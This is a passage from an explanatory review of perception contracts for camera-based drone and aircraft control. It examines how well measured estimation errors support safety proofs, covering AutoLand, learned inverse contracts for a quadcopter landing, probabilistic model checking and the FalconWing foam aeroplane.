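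They tested the method on real drones, with a printed marker on the target for easy detection. When the pursuer followed an elliptical path at a distance of 1 m, it kept the target in view 86% of the time, compared with 25% for a controller that moved only when it could see the target. The average tracking error fell from 0.98 m to 0.54 m. On a more complicated path at the same distance, visibility rose from 5% to 43%, but the average error also rose, from 1.29 m to 1.80 m. *FalconTrack* (Miao, Gandiboyina and colleagues, 2026) needs no marker and uses a model of the target's motion to keep estimating its position during short gaps in detection. The real quadrotor completed all its runs following a small model car, while a purely vision-based controller completed 60% when the car moved quickly out of view.

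Other groups try to keep robots from losing sight of their leaders. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, make it a safety requirement that each robot keep its leader in its camera's field of view. The bounds on the robot's vision error depend on where the leader appears in that view and tighten near the edge. Their guarantee is probabilistic, so it allows some estimates to fall outside their bounds, and they tested it in simulation. *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes flights with real drones under a similar visibility rule, but a motion-capture system supplied the positions instead of the cameras.

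## How far measured camera errors support claims about real flight

The proof behind a perception contract holds only if the estimate at every step of a flight lies inside the contract. None of the case studies establishes this. For AutoLand, the group aimed for a contract that covers 90% of the observer's estimates, and for the drone formation it fitted one contract to 99% of its samples and another to 90%. Even with 99% coverage, a long flight would probably include some estimates outside the contract.

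### Fourteen misses per landing

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li and colleagues recorded about 30,000 estimates during their 30 simulated landings in safe light. Of these, 29,590 lay inside the contract, or about 98.6%. The remaining 410 or so come to about 14 per landing. If misses were independent of each other, the chance that a landing of 1,000 steps had none would be

0.9863¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000001,

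or about one in a million.

Real misses are not independent. The observer always returns the same estimate for the same state and light, and the light stays constant during a simulated landing, so one bad stretch of the approach can produce many misses in a row. Li and colleagues don't say how the misses were spread across landings. Some landings may have had none, but at least one had a miss, because it left the reachable set. The theorem covers only the landings without a miss.

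A miss need not do any harm, because the reachable set allows for the worst permitted error at every step, and real errors seldom all push the same way. In the one-dimensional example, the contract permits an error of 0.2 when the vehicle is at the centre. If the estimate there is off by 0.5, the vehicle moves only 0.25 from the centre, and the limit is 1. AutoLand reacts even less. With about four steps per second and the controller's published settings, a single height estimate that is 10 m wrong would shift the aircraft by roughly 2 cm. A long series of errors in the same direction would matter far more.

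This helps explain how all 30 landings could meet the requirement despite the misses. But the theorem doesn't cover flights with misses, so the evidence that those flights are safe is limited to 30 test runs.

Measurements could close the gap only if the miss rate were much lower. The chance of at least one miss in a landing is at most the number of steps multiplied by the average miss rate, so a rate of one in 100,000 would keep at least 99% of 1,000-step landings free of misses. To support that rate with 99.9% confidence, an engineer would need about 690,000 independent samples with no misses, drawn from the states that the aircraft actually visits. The contract would probably have to be much wider to pass this test, and the safety proof might then fail.

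The engineer could also test whole landings, which avoids any assumption about how misses cluster. At the same confidence, 688 landings without a miss would support the 99% claim. But 688 safe landings would show directly that at least 99% of landings are safe, without a contract. The contract is useful because engineers can test the observer on separate images without flying the aircraft. If they change the controller, they can redo the proof and keep the image tests, provided the aircraft still visits states that those tests represent well.

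In the simulated drone race, the contract covered 93.6% of the estimates in 20 test flights, well above the 70% target. But a contract is defined for estimates that depend only on the current state and environment. The particle filter also uses information from earlier images, so its estimates depend on the flight so far. Li and colleagues drew their samples along the planned route to make them resemble real flights, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

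### Testing a contract on its own data

Even the claim of 90% average coverage isn't strictly established, because DaRePC tests each contract on the same samples it used for fitting, and Hoeffding's inequality requires samples that weren't used for fitting. Li and colleagues don't discuss this objection.

The search also introduces bias. DaRePC refits the contract in every round and stops at the first contract for which the proof succeeds, so it favours contracts that are too narrow by chance.

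Fresh data would solve both problems. The group could fix the final contract and range of light, render about 34,500 new images and count how many estimates fall within the contract. Hoeffding's inequality would then apply as stated. The 30 test landings were also fresh data, but the 1,000 estimates within each landing are not independent. If each landing counts as one observation, the inequality shows only that average coverage is at least about 76%, at 95% confidence.

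Another option is a bound that remains valid for a contract fitted to the same data. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, prove one for a neural network that predicts where the true value lies. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nε²),

true error rate ≤ average training loss + (12L/α) √(p/N) + ε.

Here N is the number of samples, p is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, L is an upper limit on how strongly the parameters affect the result, and α is a setting of the training loss. The middle term accounts for the network's flexibility, since a network with more parameters can fit its training data more closely without doing better on new data.

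Sun and colleagues trained on 5,000 samples, and their published layer sizes imply about 10,900 parameters. The middle term of the bound is then about 17.7 times L/α. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative unless L/α is below about 0.056, and they give no value for L or α. Their measurements on new flights are much better evidence than the theorem.

### Working back from the estimate

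An onboard computer never has access to the true state, so it can't use an ordinary perception contract in flight. An inverse perception contract instead maps each estimate to a set that should contain the true value.

In the one-dimensional example, the contract permits an error of up to 0.2 + 0.1|x|, where x is the true position. If the estimate is 0.5 and the error is within this limit, the true position is between about 0.27 and 0.78. The range extends further above the estimate than below it because the permitted error grows with distance from the centre.

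Sun and colleagues trained a network on recorded pairs of estimated and true positions, rather than inverting an existing contract. The network returns an ellipsoid for each new estimate. The training penalises both true positions that fall outside their ellipsoids and large ellipsoids. Without the second penalty, the network could avoid any penalty by always returning an ellipsoid as large as the room.

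The learned version gives a weaker guarantee than an exact inverse. If an ordinary contract covers every possible estimate, its inverse always contains the true value. The learned ellipsoid contains it only with high probability, averaged over the positions and speeds in flights like the recorded ones.

### Landing a real quadcopter

The group used these ellipsoids to land a real quadcopter, 36 cm across, on a pad whose position it didn't know. It had to switch off its motors inside a small box above the pad, 10 cm long, 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. After each measurement it followed a simple rule:

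- If the ellipsoid is small enough to fit in a box of that size, fly to the middle of its top and switch off the motors.
- Otherwise, fly towards its centre, stop at its surface and measure again.

A short geometric argument shows that if the last ellipsoid contains the pad's true position, the chosen switch-off point is inside the target box. This condition is much easier to meet than AutoLand's, because the final decision needs only one correct ellipsoid, while AutoLand's proof needs about 1,000 correct estimates in a row.

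But the rule also selects which measurements to trust, and the average error rate might not apply to them. In tests on new flights, the true position fell outside the ellipsoid 0.19% of the time. If one measurement in twenty gave a small ellipsoid and all the misses were among them, the error rate of the trusted measurements would be almost 4%. Sun and colleagues don't report this rate separately. Their sample size is also unclear. They describe about 300 measurements per setting, but one miss in 300 would be 0.33%, and a rate of 0.19% would fit one miss in about 525.

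With the learned ellipsoids, the quadcopter landed safely in all 10 runs, with the pad in a different random place each time. The baseline, which used the same rule with a tiny fixed ellipsoid and so always accepted its first measurement, succeeded in 1 of 10. The comparison shows the value of deciding when to measure again, but not that the quadcopter needed a learned contract, because a rule that always took a second measurement from closer to the pad might also have done well. With only 10 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence.

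The laboratory made the task easier. A motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras around the room, gave the quadcopter its own position and speed, and the pad carried a printed marker, similar to a QR code, that standard software can locate easily. Most of the error arose because the camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised, so the software combined an image from one moment with a position from another. The experiment therefore tested how a drone can allow for errors it can't observe directly, but not how well it can find an unmarked pad in difficult light.

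Sun and colleagues also do not guarantee that the process ends. A new measurement may not be more accurate than the last one, so in principle the quadcopter could keep measuring until its battery ran out.

### When conditions change

The same experiment shows how quickly a learned contract can fail. Sun and colleagues increased the number of images in the camera software's buffer without retraining the contract, so each image was older by the time the computer used it.

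| Buffer size | Share of true positions outside the ellipsoid |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

The pad, the marker and the vision software stayed the same. At the camera's full rate of 60 images per second, four extra images would add about 0.07 seconds of delay. A drone moving at 1 m/s covers 7 cm in that time, more than the 5 cm of sideways room in the target box.

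Sun and colleagues read the rising error as a sign that the ellipsoids are not needlessly large, which is fair. But a tight contract leaves little room for conditions its designers didn't include, and the ellipsoid gives the drone no way to detect that the delay has changed. The researchers did plan for one kind of change, a different camera mounting angle. The network remains usable at a new angle because it works in coordinates relative to the camera.

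In their 2025 survey, Mitra and colleagues write more generally that assurances from contracts built on recorded data hold only within a "narrow operational design domain". They add that a simulator may not match the place where the vehicle will operate. Retraining is a further problem, because companies keep updating their neural networks and each update changes the observer whose errors the contract describes. They list how to transfer proofs from one version of a network to the next as an open question.

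### Allowing for errors with probabilities

In 2025, Peper and colleagues, including Mitra, proposed a method that allows for occasional large errors and calculates their effect on safety. The researchers divide the possible states into small tiles and record how often the observer returns each kind of estimate in each tile. Because the data are limited, they give the probability of each kind of estimate as an interval, such as 2% to 6%. A program called a model checker then finds the combination of probabilities within these intervals that is worst for safety. The result is a minimum probability that the vehicle completes its task safely.

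To move the vehicle to a new environment, the researchers collect new data there and calculate how likely it is that the new probabilities fall within the old intervals. The final guarantee has two levels. An engineer might be 95% confident that the model fits the new environment and, if it does, know that at least 90% of runs will be safe.

The researchers tested the method on two small problems. In the first, a simulated agent moved towards a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model checker guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs, and the agent succeeded in all of them, so the guarantee was correct but cautious. When the researchers shifted the estimates by 2.45 units or more, the agent's success rate fell to about 50% or lower, and the method gave no confidence that the old model still applied. They left out smaller shifts, where an engineer would most need help,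 because they couldn't clearly classify them as old or new conditions.

The second problem was "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car rocks back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to climb out. A neural network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The method guaranteed success with a probability of 99.91% from two reported starting states, but in both, the car was already moving fast towards the goal and was only a few steps away.

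The theorem for new environments applies only if the model fits in every tile. Some tiles had so little data that the worst result was uninformative, so Peper and colleagues reported the median confidence across tiles instead. The median can be high even when the model doesn't fit in many of the tiles. The model also resamples the environment at every step, whereas a low sun stays low throughout a landing and can cause the same error repeatedly.

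The method would also be hard to apply to AutoLand. At twenty tiles per variable, the car's two variables require 400 tiles, but the aircraft's six require 64 million. Peper and colleagues list fixed-wing landing as future work.

### Checking every view of a scene

The other 2025 response uses a calculation instead of samples. In a second paper titled *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) extend Li and colleagues' method for bounding every image a camera could take from a range of positions in a reconstructed scene. For each pixel, they compute the lowest and highest colour values the camera could record from anywhere in that range. They then pass these values to a neural-network verifier, which computes bounds on the network's output for any image between them.

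For a network that estimates position, this could prove conformance rather than only measure it. The proof would cover every camera position in the range, but only for the reconstructed scene, so it would apply to real flight only if that scene matched reality.

The group has not applied the method to a landing. The paper uses an airport scene only to compute bounds on the images, which took 27 minutes for a camera roll of about 1.5° at 160 by 160 pixels. The position estimates are for objects in the camera's view, including a model of an aeroplane seen from outside. In one test the camera moved over a range of 6 m, which the researchers divided into small intervals. They proved that the position error stayed within 20% in 23.3% of the intervals. Sampling found no error above 20% in 52.4% of them. The difference includes intervals where the bounds were too loose to prove the limit, and possibly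 some where sampling missed a larger error.

These experiments also have no controller. The camera positions are given in advance, so a wrong estimate never changes where the camera goes next. Ji and colleagues leave inaccurate scenes and the verification of visual control to future work.

### From simulation to aircraft

Two aerospace companies took an early interest in perception contracts. In January 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that Sierra Nevada was testing the group's safety guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to use the method that year while landing an experimental aeroplane. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's AI chief technologist, said that simulations with Mitra's algorithm had improved how an aeroplane lined up before landing. The article gives no flight data, so it is evidence that companies were interested in the method, but not that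 the landings were safe.

Margineantu described two tasks in landing, lining up with the runway and making sure it is clear. He said the work with Mitra aimed at guarantees for both. The AutoLand contracts address only the first. They limit errors in the aircraft's position and orientation, so an aircraft could satisfy them while descending towards a truck on the runway.

The group has since landed a real fixed-wing aircraft by camera. *FalconWing* (Miao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a 150 g foam aeroplane with a 70 cm wingspan. It carries a 9 g camera and uses no motion capture or motion sensors for control. A computer on the ground receives the video and sends back commands 20 times per second. The group trained the controller entirely in a simulator it built from about 2,000 photographs of the indoor flying area.

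In each of ten trials, a human pilot flew the aeroplane to about 20 m from the landing pad and handed over control. The aeroplane landed on the pad eight times. In both failures, the nose was pointing steeply down at handover and the video flickered. Miao and colleagues report an average distance from the centreline of 41 cm at touchdown, but their individual results for the eight successful landings average 51 cm. They seem to have divided the total by all ten trials. The pad extends 1 m either side of the centreline, so the larger average is still well within it.

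The pilot could take back control at any time. A monitor also compared successive images and alerted the pilot if they differed too much for a quarter of a second. This check doesn't need the true position, but it can detect only corrupted video, not a wrong command based on a clear picture.

No perception contract or safety proof in the paper covers these landings. The controller turns an image and the last 30 commands directly into new commands, so it produces no position estimate for a contract to limit. The flying area also had no motion-capture system to supply true positions. The group trained a separate network to estimate the aeroplane's position, with an average error of 42 cm, but didn't use it for control because its estimates jumped from one image to the next.

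A proof would also have to account for errors unrelated to the camera. The theorem for AutoLand assumes that the formulas for the aircraft's motion are correct. For FalconWing, Miao and colleagues had to estimate those formulas from flight data, and after one second the predicted position was off by about 16 cm on average. Their model also leaves out wind.
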